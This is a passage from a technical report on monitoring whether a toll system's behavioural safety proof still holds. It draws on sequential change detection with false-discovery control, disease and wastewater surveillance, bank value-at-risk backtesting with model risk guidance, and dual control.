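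| Rank | Total (dollars) | Threshold, 104,000/rank | Reached? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60,000 | 104,000 | No |
| 2 | 45,000 | 52,000 | No |
| 3 | 36,000 | 34,667 | Yes |
| 4 | 27,000 | 26,000 | Yes |
| 5 | 9,000 | 20,800 | No |

If no lower rank reaches its threshold either, e-d-BH flags the first four indicators, and e-d-Bonferroni flags none.

A short proof shows that e-d-BH keeps the EOP within $\alpha$. If it flags $N$ indicators, each flagged indicator has a total $M$ of at least $K/(\alpha N)$, so $1/N$ is at most $\alpha M/K$. Each false flag adds $1/N$ to the false share, so the false share is at most $\alpha/K$ times the sum of the unchanged indicators' totals. There are at most $K$ of these totals, and each averages at most $\mathbb{E}[\tau]$, so the FDR is at most $\alpha\,\mathbb{E}[\tau]$, as the EOP bound requires.

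For e-d-Bonferroni, a similar argument limits the expected number of false flags, which is a stronger guarantee. The difference matters once some indicators have really changed. If up to nine have changed, e-d-BH guarantees an average of only 52 weeks before the first false flag, while e-d-Bonferroni still guarantees 520.

### How fast the two procedures are

For independent, normally distributed streams, Dandapanthula and Ramdas prove that both procedures reach the shortest possible worst-case delay, about $\ln(1/\alpha)/I$, as $\alpha$ shrinks towards zero. This result leaves out the number of indicators, $K$, whose effect is negligible only when $\alpha$ is extremely small. In the city's case $\ln(1/\alpha)$ is 6.3 and the omitted $\ln K$ is 5.3, so the result is a poor guide to the actual delay, and the thresholds are more informative. By the delay formula, e-d-BH needs about 74 weeks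 if ten indicators shift together by half a standard deviation, and about 61 if 50 do. E-d-Bonferroni needs 92 in both cases.

Their simulations show the same pattern. They monitored 100 independent streams for 400 periods, shifted some of them by half a standard deviation, and measured how long each method took to flag 80% of the shifted streams.

| Method | Chance of any false alarm if nothing changes | Delay, 10 streams change | Delay, 50 streams change |
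|---|---|---|---|
| e-d-BH | 3% | 85 | 77 |
| e-d-Bonferroni | 3% | 104 | 112 |
| Lee and colleagues | 6% | 77 | 68 |
| Separate detectors, no allowance for their number | 97% | 61 | 68 |

Lee and colleagues' method was faster than e-d-BH and its false alarm rate was still low, but its guarantee does not cover a city that acts on the first alarm. Correct prior knowledge can speed up detection further. One method was based on the assumption that each stream had an even chance of changing at some point. When this was true, the method made its first report after 26 periods, compared with 53 for e-d-BH, and about 4% of its flags were false. But it raised a false alarm in 95% of runs in which nothing changed.

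Identifying which streams changed also takes longer than detecting a change. In another simulation, half of 50 streams shifted by 0.4 standard deviations, and every method had an average run length of about 1,000. Summing the CUSUMs raised an alarm after 8 periods, while e-d-BH took 27 to flag its first stream. The city could use a pooled detector to start an investigation and e-d-BH to decide which tolls to suspend, as long as the two share one allowance for false alarms.

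### Which guarantees survive dependence

Social indicators are rarely independent, so their false alarms come in clusters, with longer quiet periods in between. This dependence doesn't change the expected number of false alarms, which is still about 20 a year for 200 separate detectors with the original threshold.

Correlation between indicators affects pooling much more. If every pair of the 200 indicators has a correlation of 0.2, the standard deviation of their sum is 6.4 times what it would be if they were independent. A rise that should occur by chance in one week in 740 then occurs in about one week in three. A city could correct for this if it knew the correlations, but a new toll system provides little data for estimating them.

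Averaging the e-detectors is safer. Shin and colleagues show that an average of e-detectors is itself an e-detector, so raising an alarm when the average reaches 520 still gives an average run length of at least 520 weeks, however the indicators depend on each other. But averaging detects changes more slowly, because it doesn't multiply the evidence from different indicators together and so loses most of the benefit of pooling.

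The FDR guarantee is similarly robust. Benjamini and Hochberg's original procedure requires independent tests or a particular kind of positive dependence, as *Carefree multiple testing with e-processes* (2025) notes. Wang and Ramdas (2020), in *False discovery rate control with e-values*, proved that e-BH, the version on which e-d-BH builds, needs no such condition. However, *Boosting e-BH via conditional calibration* (2024) reports that e-BH's actual FDR is often far below the permitted level, so it misses changes it could have flagged.

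Each bet must also be fair to someone who has seen the past of every indicator, not just the one the bet is about, and social data can easily violate this condition. Suppose a rise in new exemptions this week predicts a weaker response to the toll next week. A bet on the response might look fair to someone who has seen only past responses but unfair to someone who has also seen the exemptions. The city therefore has to set its bets using all the indicators together. Dandapanthula and Ramdas give one fairly undemanding way to do this, betting only on whether each figure lands above or below its forecast. Such a bet is fair if errors in both directions are equally likely given everything seen so far.

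A recession would violate even that condition, because it makes many forecasts wrong in the same direction. If 50 indicators then drift harmlessly within the proof's limits, e-d-BH may flag them all. Those flags would also lower the threshold for the next indicator from 104,000 dollars to about 2,000. The remedy is again to bet against the proof's limits rather than last year's behaviour.

### What false alarms cost and how operators respond

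Suppose any alarm suspends the tolls on all 40 roads for two weeks while engineers investigate. With a false alarm after every 2.6 weeks of operation, the tolls would be off 43% of the time. With one every 520 weeks, they would be off 0.4% of the time. During a suspension, queues return, buses run late, and people who had moved their journeys to cheaper hours have no reason to keep doing so. Frequent suspensions could therefore change the behaviour the city is trying to measure. In a system that pays out benefits, a suspension could leave families unable to pay their rent.

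Staff also learn from experience how much to trust an alarm. If drivers leave the proved range once every 2,000 days, as in the earlier example, 200 uncorrected detectors raise about 110 false alarms for each real change. An operator who assumes that every alarm is false will be right 99% of the time. Ignoring alarms is therefore understandable, but it leaves the response time $R$ in the harm formula with no upper limit. Raising the thresholds is less dangerous because the city can calculate the added delay.

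Martin, Satterthwaite and Barnett (2026), in *Sequential Control of False Positives in Online Change Point Detection*, warn of this kind of alert fatigue among people who monitor psychiatric patients through smartphone data. They limit the chance of any false alarm within a moving window, such as the next 30 days, which managers can compare with the number of alarms their staff can handle. They set the threshold by simulating data in which nothing changes. Because tests on successive days share most of their data, this method allows a more sensitive threshold than treating each day as a separate test, and it detected more of the real changes in their simulations.

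The city can also shorten the delay by monitoring fewer indicators or by dividing its allowance for false alarms unequally. Dropping the three indicators on each road that the proof does not use leaves 80 of the 200, which shortens the delay only from 92 weeks to 85. If the city instead keeps all 200 and gives half of the allowance to the five indicators whose failure would do the most harm, the delay for those five falls to 68 weeks, and the delay for the other 195 rises only to 98.

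## How early disease surveillance detects outbreaks

Health departments have spent more than 20 years watching many noisy indicators at once and deciding which alarms need a response. Their main tool is *syndromic surveillance*, which tracks symptoms and other early signs of illness instead of waiting for confirmed diagnoses. The data include calls to medical helplines, visits to doctors and emergency departments, and pharmacy sales. Google Flu Trends applied the same idea to web searches.

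People often buy medicine or call a helpline before they see a doctor. *Syndromic Surveillance*, a review (Getsova and Rangelova, 2026), reports that sales of cough and fever remedies rose about 2.8 days before the matching emergency visits, and sales of diarrhoea remedies about two weeks before doctors confirmed outbreaks. These figures come from separate studies and depend on local habits. A Japanese study found that pharmacy sales added little to flu monitoring.

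Health officials, like a city monitoring its drivers, have to infer changes in a population from indirect, seasonal data, and changes in behaviour can mislead both. England's surveillance service began in 1999 with weekly faxes about one region's "cold or flu" calls, and by 2024 it covered more than 200,000 patient contacts a day. Elliot, Hughes and colleagues (2024) explain in *From Fax to Secure File Transfer Protocol* that patients' habits and the health services changed so much over those 25 years that old baselines are hard to compare with new data.

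Health officials know more about what they are trying to detect than people monitoring a verified model of drivers do. In an outbreak, more people than usual have a known set of symptoms, and a laboratory can usually confirm the cause later, so staff can learn which alarms were real. Drivers can leave the range of behavior that a proof assumes in ways nobody has listed, and no laboratory test can confirm that they have.

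### The anthrax simulation

Fear of bioterrorism motivated much of the early funding, but real attacks are too rare to show how well surveillance would work. In *Evaluating Detection of an Inhalational Anthrax Outbreak*, Buckeridge, Owens and colleagues (2006) therefore simulated releases of 1, 0.1 and 0.01 kilograms of anthrax spores in the Norfolk area of Virginia, 1,000 times each. Their model covered the spread of the spores, infection, the course of the illness and patients' decisions to seek care. The researchers added the resulting visits to real clinic records, starting on a random date in 2003, and ran a CUSUM on the errors of a daily forecast.

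They compared this with ordinary medicine, in which a doctor orders a blood culture and a laboratory finds the bacterium. Doctors found the outbreak an average of 3.7 days after the largest release and 4.1 days after the smallest, although the paper's discussion gives a range of 3.7 to 4.6 days.

| Release | One false alarm every | Outbreaks surveillance detected | Average day of detection | Detected before doctors | Average time gained |
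|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 kg | 10 days | 100% | 3.1 | 59% | 1.0 day |
| 1 kg | 40 days | 98% | 4.3 | 28% | 8 hours |
| 0.01 kg | 10 days | 94% | 3.6 | 51% | 1.1 days |
| 0.01 kg | 40 days | 82% | 5.1 | 19% | 8 hours |

Surveillance detected outbreaks about a day earlier than doctors only when it was allowed one false alarm every ten days. Reducing false alarms to one every 40 days delayed detection by only another 1.2 to 1.5 days, but doctors detected outbreaks so quickly that this delay removed most of surveillance's lead.

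Buckeridge and colleagues cite estimates that a one-day delay in treatment after an attack could cause thousands of deaths. But if such an attack happened once in 50 years, a false alarm every ten days would mean about 1,800 false alarms for each real attack. Some health departments wait a day for a second alarm before they act, which would cancel the benefit of detecting an attack a day earlier.

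### How large an outbreak has to be

In *A simulation study comparing aberration detection algorithms for syndromic surveillance*, Jackson, Baer and colleagues (2007) tested six algorithms on emergency department records from the Seattle area. They created 310 outbreak signals of different shapes, with 5 to 50 extra cases over 1 to 32 days. They started each signal on 183 different dates in each of four real data series, which gave 226,920 data sets. They allowed each algorithm one alert per 100 days.

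The best algorithm, a regression that accounted for weekdays, months and holidays, detected 54% of the outbreaks. The other five detected between 34% and 45%. The weakest compared each day with the previous seven, so a slow outbreak could raise the baseline it was compared with. A version that left a two-day gap between the baseline and the day being tested detected 39%.

Detection depended heavily on how large the outbreak was relative to normal variation. The regression detected 85% of outbreaks in a series that averaged 2 cases a day, but only 28% in one that averaged 60. When flu-like illness doubled from 35 cases to 70 for a single day, the regression raised an alert 84% of the time, compared with 46% when there were 20 extra cases instead of 35. None of the algorithms reliably detected small or slowly growing outbreaks, which doctors are also most likely to miss.

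A simpler system in the Solomon Islands had even more trouble. Ten clinics and hospitals there send weekly counts of patients with any of five sets of symptoms. *Epidemic surveillance in a low resource setting* (Craig, Joshua and colleagues, 2018) describes a 2017 evaluation that added simulated outbreaks to the system's real records. In some outbreaks, all the extra patients appeared in one week, and in others they were spread over up to four weeks.

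| Extra patients, relative to the expected number | Median share of outbreaks detected |
|---|---|
| 50% | 11.8% |
| 100% | 21.3% |
| 150% | 27.5% |
| 200% | 40.5% |

The false alert rate was 10.8%. If that is a share of weekly counts, each set of symptoms at each site produced a false alert about every nine weeks.

England's system has far more data, but it still detects an outbreak only after many people fall ill. Colón-González, Lake and colleagues (2018) ran simulated epidemics through its detection method in *A methodological framework for the evaluation of syndromic surveillance systems*. The method detected every flu pandemic. With the best data source, visits to family doctors, it detected the fastest-spreading pandemic after a median of 47 days, when about 14,200 people had symptoms, and the slowest after 102 days, when about 9,400 did. For a parasite in one area's water supply,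 700 to 1,300 people had to have symptoms before the method had an even chance of detecting the outbreak, and the alarm came after about 18 to 21 days. Colón-González and colleagues question whether such a late alarm would be useful.

Expanding emergency department data from 7% of the country to all of it cut the delay in detecting the fastest pandemic from 64 days to 42.

### Lead times in real data

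Van den Wijngaard, van Asten and colleagues (2010), in *Syndromic Surveillance for Local Outbreaks of Lower-Respiratory Infections*, searched Dutch hospital records from 1999 to 2006 for local clusters of lung infections, using only the data up to each date. Their method would have flagged a 1999 outbreak of Legionnaires' disease two days before the official alarm and a 2006 outbreak of the same disease three days after the official alarm. They used diagnoses from the end of each hospital stay, so a live system might have been slower.

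The search found 35 clusters, about five a year. Two were the outbreaks, 21 coincided with flu or another common respiratory virus, and 11 had no clear explanation. The last was a clerical error in which someone had registered one patient under 28 identifiers.

More recent evaluations often measure how far one data series runs ahead of another by shifting one in time until the two match best. *Establishing and validating syndromic surveillance of gastrointestinal infections* (2025) reports that, by this measure, German emergency department data on stomach infections ran about a week ahead of laboratory reports. The paper recommends the surveillance system for medium and large outbreaks.

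Many health departments now also test sewage for viruses, which people can shed whether or not they seek care. The amount of warning this gives depends on what other data officials are tracking. Irwin, Prystajecky and colleagues (2026) found in *Wastewater surveillance as an early warning indicator for norovirus* that norovirus levels in British Columbia's sewage led hospital admissions by two weeks but did not lead emergency visits. The two-week lead is uncertain, because the correlation with admissions was only slightly higher with a two-week shift (0.71) than with no shift (0.69).

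The lead also varies between diseases and periods. *Wastewater Monitoring During the COVID-19 Pandemic in the Veneto Region, Italy* (2025) reports that the coronavirus peaked in sewage about five days before reported cases did. *Long-Term Sewage Survey of SARS-CoV-2, Influenza A and Respiratory Syncytial Virus* (2025) also reports a five-day lead for the coronavirus in a city of a million people, but a lead of nine or ten days for flu and none for respiratory syncytial virus. In prisons, sewage signals ran one to two weeks behind existing surveillance in the summer of 2022, according to *Evaluation of wastewater surveillance for SARS-CoV-2 in a prison population* (2024).

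Sweden's weekly sewage tests gave no consistent early warning of coronavirus cases in 2023 and 2024. *Evaluation of wastewater SARS-CoV-2 surveillance for monitoring COVID-19 trends and early warning* (Ohlson, Rehn and colleagues, 2026) covers 19 treatment plants that serve 43% of the population. With the best settings, 63% to 74% of rises in virus levels in sewage coincided with a rise in reported cases.

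Three measles outbreaks in the United States show that wastewater testing can detect the virus before cases are reported, but delays in getting results can reduce or eliminate the warning time. *Notes from the Field* (2026) reports that sewage samples in Oregon contained the virus ten weeks before the first reported case in 2024, but researchers discovered this only in retrospect. In Wisconsin, a treatment plant took a sample on 2 February 2026 and the result came on 5 February. The state learned of a confirmed case later that day, according to *Genotype-Specific Detection of Measles Virus Using Wastewater Surveillance* (2026). The timing was better in Colorado, where Jensen, Gidfar and colleagues (2026), in another report titled *Notes from the Field*, describe a detection in August 2025 about a week before two reported cases. Officials used the detection to encourage doctors to keep recommending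 vaccination.

Rare diseases are harder to detect in sewage. *Monkeypox Virus Surveillance in Wastewater, North Carolina, USA, October 2023–May 2025* (Snyder, Clerkin and colleagues, 2026) compared 801 samples with 45 reported cases of mpox. Of the 142 samples taken within 17 days of a reported local case, only 15 (10.6%) tested positive. Another 32 positive samples had no matching case, although some may have reflected unreported infections.

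Counting only the stronger signals reduced these unmatched detections from 32 to 15, but it also reduced the matched ones from 15 to 2. The share of detections that matched a case therefore fell from 32% to 12%.

### How staff triage alarms

England's surveillance team raised about 100 statistical alarms a day between 2013 and 2015. Lake, Colón-González and colleagues (2019), in *Machine learning to refine decision making within a syndromic surveillance service*, describe how staff sorted them. An analyst first scored each alarm on four questions:

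- How far above normal is the count?
- Has the alarm repeated?
- Do other data sources show the same rise?
- Does it run against the national trend?

If the total was high enough, a consultant epidemiologist usually did a second review of the alarm, checking whether the rise was unusual for the season, concentrated in one place or age group, or accompanied by more severe illness. The team then issued an alert, kept monitoring or took no action.

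| Decision | Alarms | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Alert | 62 | 0.1% |
| Monitor | 380 | 0.6% |
| No action | 67,063 | 99.3% |

This many false alarms would exceed any usual limit on the false discovery rate. The system remained workable because an alarm only led someone to look at the data, and the first review ruled out nearly all of them. Even at five minutes per alarm, though, the reviews would take more than eight hours a day. By 2024 the team was assessing more than 50 alarms each working day, according to Elliot and colleagues.

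Lake and colleagues also trained simple classifiers to reproduce these decisions. The one they recommended identified 32 of the 62 alerts but labelled 72 other alarms as alerts. They concluded that the experts used knowledge missing from the records, and that software should support their decisions without replacing them. The records can't show how often the experts were right, because they contain the team's decisions and not the true state of public health.

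The share of useful alarms varies widely among other systems. *Effectiveness of dynamic epidemic intelligence networks for early detection and intervention* (2026), a meta-analysis, found that an average of 36% of alerts matched real events, with individual studies ranging from 6% to 95%. In Ontario, health units took some action after 48% of 1,969 alerts, according to *Evaluation of the ability of standardized supports to improve public health response*, which counted a wide range of responses as action. *Automated surveillance of 911 call data* (2011) describes a water contamination detection system that raised 85 alarms, all false. Its users decided that five alarms a month were too many and added a stricter rule.

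### How long triage takes

The first check of a report or alarm usually takes hours or days. *Community-based surveillance programme evaluation using the platform Nyss* (2024) reports that Red Crescent supervisors in Somalia checked 75% of community volunteers' reports within 12 hours in one region and 93% in another. During the Tokyo Olympics, officials collected each day's data at 15:00 and assessed them at a daily conference, according to *Multisource surveillance conducted by the Tokyo Metropolitan Government*. England's team reviewed alarms only on weekdays, so an alarm raised on a Friday night could wait until Monday.

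Deciding to act on an alert can take much longer than reporting it. In the Solomon Islands, the health ministry sent out 94% of its weekly reports within 48 hours, but Craig and colleagues found that nobody had clear rules for responding to an alert. Officials hesitated to commit scarce resources without proof, and proof usually required sending samples to an overseas laboratory, which took up to three weeks.

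Staff at a nursing home that tested its sewage for the coronavirus watched residents more closely after the first detections, but introduced stricter measures only once confirmed cases rose, according to *Detecting and supporting COVID-19 outbreak response in a small-scale nursing home* (2026). If officials wait for confirmation before acting on an early signal, they lose most of the advance warning it provides.

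### What a city could borrow

Triage could let the toll city keep its detectors sensitive. With 200 indicators and no correction for their number, the city would face about 20 false alarms a year, far fewer than England's team handles. If the city investigated each alarm instead of suspending tolls, it could avoid the 42 weeks of extra delay that stricter thresholds cause.

The small size of the change is a greater concern. If drivers' response falls from 200 cars per dollar to 160, arrivals at the 6-dollar toll rise by only 6%, from 3,800 to 4,040 an hour. The Solomon Islands system missed nearly nine in ten outbreaks that brought 50% more patients. The city should be able to detect smaller changes than that, because counts of thousands of cars vary less in proportion than counts of a few patients, but a change large enough to invalidate the proof could still look like an ordinary busy week.

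Surveillance also saves time only if it detects a problem before something else would. Without it, a doctor would detect anthrax with a blood test, but the city might not learn that the toll system had failed until an ambulance crew got stuck at the blocked junction. To confirm an alarm sooner, the city would need a comparable test, such as charging 6 dollars on a quiet morning and counting the cars.

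## How banks and their supervisors test risk models in use

Bank supervisors decide much of their response to an alarm before it sounds, while health departments mostly decide afterwards. Since the late 1990s, a bank that uses its own risk model to calculate how much capital it needs has had to compare the model's forecasts with its daily results, and published rules set the consequences when too many forecasts fail. Market prices depend on what people decide to buy and sell, so these models are indirectly models of human behaviour.

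### Value-at-risk and the yearly count

A bank's *value-at-risk* (VaR) is a loss it expects to exceed only rarely. If its one-day VaR at the 99% level is 10 million dollars, it expects to lose more than that on about one trading day in 100. A day when the loss exceeds the VaR is an *exception*.

The standard test comes from the *Supervisory Framework for the Use of "Backtesting"* (1996) by the Basel Committee, a group of bank supervisors that sets international standards. Every quarter, the bank counts its exceptions over the last 250 trading days, about a year. An accurate model produces 2.5 exceptions on average.

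Trading during the day can cause an exception even if the forecast was sound. Fee income can hide a bad forecast by offsetting losses that VaR should have covered. The Basel Committee therefore urged banks to run the test twice, once on their actual results and once on the results they would have had with the previous evening's positions. Under its current rules, in *Internal models approach*, the larger of the two exception counts applies, and a day with missing data counts as an exception.

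The toll city would need both precautions. A police officer who turns cars away from a full bridge shortens the queue without making drivers more responsive to price. If the traffic counters tend to fail on the busiest mornings, ignoring those mornings would make the model look better than it is.

### A graded response

Banks hold capital to absorb losses. Under the original rules, as the economist Jose Lopez describes them, a bank had to hold the larger of its latest two-week VaR and a multiple of the 60-day average of that figure, plus a charge for the credit risk of individual holdings. The multiple depended on the number of exceptions.

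| Zone | Exceptions in 250 days | Multiple, 1996 rules | Multiple, current rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 0–4 | 3.00 | 1.50 |
| Amber (originally yellow) | 5 | 3.40 | 1.70 |
| | 6 | 3.50 | 1.76 |
| | 7 | 3.65 | 1.83 |
| | 8 | 3.75 | 1.88 |
| | 9 | 3.85 | 1.92 |
| Red | 10 or more | 4.00 | 2.00 |

The current multiples are lower because they apply to a different measure, the average loss on the worst days. In both versions, capital rises by a third from the green zone to the red zone.

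The Committee set the increases to roughly offset the model's error. Five exceptions in 250 days suggest that losses exceed VaR 2% of the time instead of 1%. If daily results follow a normal distribution, a correct VaR would be 1.14 times the model's, so the multiple of 3 rises to 3 × 1.14, or about 3.4. The same calculation for ten exceptions gives a multiple of 4.

In the amber zone, the original rules required the bank to show that its model was sound or accept an increase in the multiple. In the red zone, the supervisor raises the multiple automatically and investigates. Supervisors can also forbid a bank to use a badly flawed model.

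A small increase in capital does a sound bank limited harm, so supervisors can require it on weak evidence. Forbidding the model on the same evidence would be much harder to justify. The city could similarly raise its maximum toll from 6 dollars to 7 after a weak alarm. If each dollar then kept away only 160 cars an hour, 3,880 an hour would arrive with the toll at 7 dollars, and the queue would still shrink. The extra margin would not last, though, if the higher toll led more drivers to seek exemptions.

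Basel instead requires an individual trading desk to calculate its capital with a standard formula set by supervisors if the desk has more than 12 exceptions in a year at the 99% level or more than 30 at the 97.5% level. Each desk must also pass a test that compares the daily profits and losses calculated by its risk model with those from the bank's full pricing system. If the correlation between the two falls below 0.7, the desk must also use the standard formula. This test can reveal that a model leaves out an important risk before that risk causes a large loss.

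### How often the count is wrong

The Basel Committee's *Guidance on use of the internal models approach* gives the error rates used to set the zones, calculated by assuming that each day's result is independent of the others.

| Exceptions needed to reject the model | Accurate model (1% exceptions) rejected | 2% model passed | 3% model passed | 4% model passed | 5% model passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
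| 5 | 10.8% | 43.9% | 12.8% | 2.7% | 0.5% |
| 7 | 1.4% | 76.4% | 37.5% | 12.5% | 3.1% |
| 10 | 0.03% | 97.0% | 77.9% | 45.5% | 19.5% |

The Committee rejected a single cut-off because of the errors it would produce. With a cut-off of five exceptions, the test rejects an accurate model about 11% of the time and passes a model with twice the proper exception rate 43.9% of the time. Raising the cut-off to ten almost eliminates false rejections, but the test then passes a model with twice the proper rate 97.0% of the time, and one with five times the proper rate about 20% of the time.

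The errors are this large because the test counts so few exceptions. An accurate model averages 2.5 exceptions a year and one with twice the proper rate averages 5, but either could easily produce 3 or 4. Over 1,000 days, the averages would be 10 and 20. Rejecting models with 15 or more exceptions would then reject about 8% of accurate models and pass about 10% of those with twice the proper rate. But this longer test needs four years of data, and the model's accuracy would have to stay the same throughout.

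These errors also add up over repeated tests. If a bank with an accurate model took the test once a year, using a new set of 250 days each time, it would have a 68% chance of landing in the amber or red zone at least once in ten years.

A yearly count is also slow to reflect a sudden change. Suppose the exception rate jumps from 1% to 4%. After $t$ trading days, the expected number of exceptions in the 250-day window is

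$$0.01(250 - t) + 0.04t = 2.5 + 0.03t.$$

This reaches 5 after 83 trading days, or four months, and 10 only after the full 250. The bank may then wait up to three months for the next quarterly count.

Counting exceptions also discards information about the size of each loss. If the exception rate doubles because normally distributed results have become more variable, the count retains only about 25% of the evidence in the full results. A sequential detector such as CUSUM could use all of that evidence without waiting for the end of the quarter.

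### Testing the count and the clustering

Statisticians have more formal tests of the same record. Kupiec (1995), in *Techniques for verifying the accuracy of risk measurement models*, proposed one that compares how well two exception rates explain the data: the promised rate $p$ and the observed rate $x/n$, where $x$ is the number of exceptions in $n$ days:

$$LR_{\text{count}} = 2\ln\frac{(1-x/n)^{n-x}\,(x/n)^x}{(1-p)^{n-x}\,p^x}.$$

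With enough data, the test statistic for an accurate model exceeds 3.84 only 5% of the time. For $n = 250$ and $p = 0.01$, the statistic is 1.96 with five exceptions and 5.50 with seven, so the test rejects the model at seven or more.

The test also rejects a model with no exceptions, for which the value is 5.03. Basel's count does not penalize this, although a VaR that losses never exceed may describe the bank's risks poorly. With only 250 days, however, the test rejects an accurate model 9.5% of the time rather than 5%, because such a model has no exceptions in 8.1% of years and seven or more in 1.4%.

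Neither Basel's count nor Kupiec's test considers when the exceptions happened. Four in a year put a bank in the green zone even if they fell on four consecutive days, which would suggest that conditions had changed and the model had not adjusted. The economist Peter Christoffersen published a test for this in 1998. It compares $q_0$, the share of ordinary days that an exception follows, with $q_1$, the share of exception days that another exception follows. If exceptions are independent, both should be close to the overall share $q$:

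$$LR_{\text{cluster}} = 2\ln\frac{(1-q_0)^{n_{00}}\,q_0^{\,n_{01}}\,(1-q_1)^{n_{10}}\,q_1^{\,n_{11}}}{(1-q)^{n_{00}+n_{10}}\,q^{\,n_{01}+n_{11}}}.$$

Here $n_{01}$ counts the ordinary days followed by an exception, $n_{11}$ counts the exceptions followed by another exception, and so on. The cut-off is again 3.84. Four exceptions on consecutive days in the middle of the year give a statistic of 23.5, and four scattered through the year give 0.1. Kupiec's and Christoffersen's statistics can be added to test both properties at once, with a cut-off of 5.99.

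The clustering test checks only whether exceptions fall on consecutive days. Four exceptions on alternate days also give 0.1, even though they too all fall within eight days. The city could have the same problem if drivers changed their behaviour only on Mondays and Fridays.

### The record of 2007 and 2008

The consultancy McKinsey reports that many banks had more than 30 days of losses above VaR during the financial crisis of 2007–08, when three to five would have been normal. *An Evaluation of Bank VaR Measures for Market Risk* (O'Brien and Szerszen, 2014) found that exceptions at a number of large banks were excessive and clustered during the crisis.

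Before the crisis, the same banks had few exceptions because their VaR was highly conservative. That record in calm markets did not show that the models would cope with turbulent ones. O'Brien and Szerszeń (2017) found in a later version of the study, *An evaluation of bank measures for market risk*, that large US banks' VaR was too conservative again after the crisis.

O'Brien and Szerszen also calculated VaR from the banks' trading revenues with a GARCH model, a standard method that updates its volatility estimate from recent price swings. During the crisis, the GARCH model had fewer exceptions than the banks' own models, and its exceptions did not cluster. Rapid updating suits a bank because a higher VaR leads it to hold more capital, but it would not widen the toll proof's margin.

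A bank with 30 exceptions in a year would have been well inside the red zone. At that rate, it would have reached ten exceptions in about four months, so supervisors could detect a failure of this size fairly quickly by counting exceptions. But the multiple cannot exceed 4. If results were normally distributed, a model whose VaR was exceeded on 12% of days would need a multiple of almost 6 to restore the intended margin. The 60-day average added a further delay, because a higher VaR took nearly three months to feed fully into it.

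It is unclear how quickly supervisors raised individual banks' multiples, but the international rules took years to change. In July 2009 the Basel Committee agreed to add a second VaR based on a year of severe market stress, and banks eventually had until the end of 2011 to comply, more than four years after the first large losses.

The 1996 rules also contain an exemption that would be dangerous if applied to a safety proof. If a "major regime shift" in markets causes the exceptions, the supervisor may simply require the bank to update its model as quickly as it can. The Committee meant this only for the most extraordinary circumstances. The exemption makes some sense for a bank, because a temporary burst of volatility need not mean that the model's design is wrong. But if a series of bad mornings on the toll system has one common cause, the city should worry more about its proof, because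 the cause may be a lasting change in how drivers behave.

### Model risk management

A statistical test only helps if somebody has to act on the result, so US bank supervisors also advise banks on how to organise the checking of their models. SR 11-7, their main guidance from April 2011, covered every kind of model a bank might rely on, including those that predict whether borrowers will repay. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, which replaced it in 2026, keeps three of its central practices.

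The first is *effective challenge*, in which objective experts examine a model critically and get it changed if necessary. They need the expertise to find faults, the independence to report them and the influence to get them fixed. Keith Winstein had the expertise and independence to challenge Google Flu Trends, but no power to change it. The city would need reviewers who do not work for the company that supplies the toll software and who have the authority to stop the system from relying on a proof that no longer holds.

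*Outcomes analysis*, such as the VaR backtest, compares a model's outputs with what happened. Banks set performance thresholds in advance and may adjust, recalibrate or rebuild a model if its errors persistently exceed them.

The third practice is *ongoing monitoring*, which checks whether a model still performs as expected when products, customers or market conditions change. In the toll system, this would include watching for changes outside the model's data, such as a new exemption or a navigation app that starts routing drivers around the toll. The city can then see that the model may be failing before any forecast turns out wrong.

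The guidance also suggests assessing a model's limitations over time. Recalibration can hide slow drift from these checks, as retraining did in the toll example, unless reviewers keep a record of the original assumptions.

### The 2026 guidance and AI

*Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), known as SR 26-2, replaced SR 11-7 on 17 April 2026. The Federal Reserve issued it with two other bank regulators, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation. They expect it to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

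The new guidance, SR 26-2, sets no enforceable standards, and supervisors will not criticise a bank merely for failing to follow it. They can still act if poor management of models leads to a violation of the law or to unsafe practices. SR 11-7 called for a review of each model at least once a year, whereas under SR 26-2 how often a bank monitors a model depends on the kind of model, how much it matters and what new data are available. A bank may use a model before validating it if the business need is urgent, ideally with limits on its use or closer monitoring.

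This flexibility is partly justified because a model that matters little doesn't need the same scrutiny as one used to set a whole bank's capital. But it removes a fixed date on which somebody has to look at the evidence. Even a yearly review can miss a problem if the reviewers use the wrong measures, as the Google Flu Trends case shows, and without a set schedule they may not review the model at all.

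SR 26-2 also excludes generative AI, which produces text and other content, and agentic AI, which acts with some independence. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) says they are excluded because they are new and changing quickly. The guidance would therefore cover a statistical model of how borrowers respond to interest rates, but not an AI agent that used the model to set those rates. An opinion piece in American Banker, *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, objects that bankers must now resolve many of the concerns about AI themselves.

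In April the agencies promised a request for information on banks' use of AI models "in the near future". The OCC's *2026 Bulletins* (2026), which runs to 13 November, does not list one.

The OCC issued a framework for its own examiners on 4 November. It uses "super intelligence" for what the government previously called artificial intelligence, and it applies mainly to the generative and agentic systems that SR 26-2 leaves out (OCC, 2026). According to *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, the framework suggests monitoring both average performance and rare events that could cause serious harm. It also suggests that banks test how they would detect a failure, suspend the system and continue without it. Like SR 26-2, it sets no enforceable requirements, and it has no equivalent of Basel's threshold of ten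 exceptions, which triggers automatic consequences.

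## Experimenting on purpose to test whether responses have changed

A bank can test its risk model against each day's trading results, but a city that charges a 3 dollar toll every morning never observes how drivers would respond to 4 dollars. It can get that evidence by probing, which means varying the toll on purpose.

### Dual control

In 1960 the Soviet engineer Alexander Feldbaum used the name dual control for the problem of choosing actions that both steer a system and reveal how it works. The best action for one purpose may be poor for the other. A driver on an icy road would learn most about the tyres' grip by braking hard, but might skid.

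Many later controllers optimize their ordinary goal plus a weighted reward for reducing uncertainty. Naveed, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Trajectory Planning for Safe Dual Control with Active Exploration*, point out that the results can depend heavily on the weight, and that such a controller may keep exploring when more information is no longer useful.

*Performance Gaps Between Open-Loop, Certainty-Equivalent, and Optimal Control Under Action-Dependent Observations* (2026) studies a controller that probes only when its ordinary actions are small, its uncertainty is high and it has not probed recently. This controller did better than one that simply acts on its best estimate, but only in a middle range of conditions. Outside that range, the probes either hurt performance more than the information helped or added little to what ordinary actions already revealed. A toll system that rarely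 changes its price is a good candidate for probing because its ordinary actions reveal little.

### What varying the toll gains and costs

Let $u_t$ be how far today's toll is above its usual level, and $y_t$ how far today's traffic is below its usual level. Then

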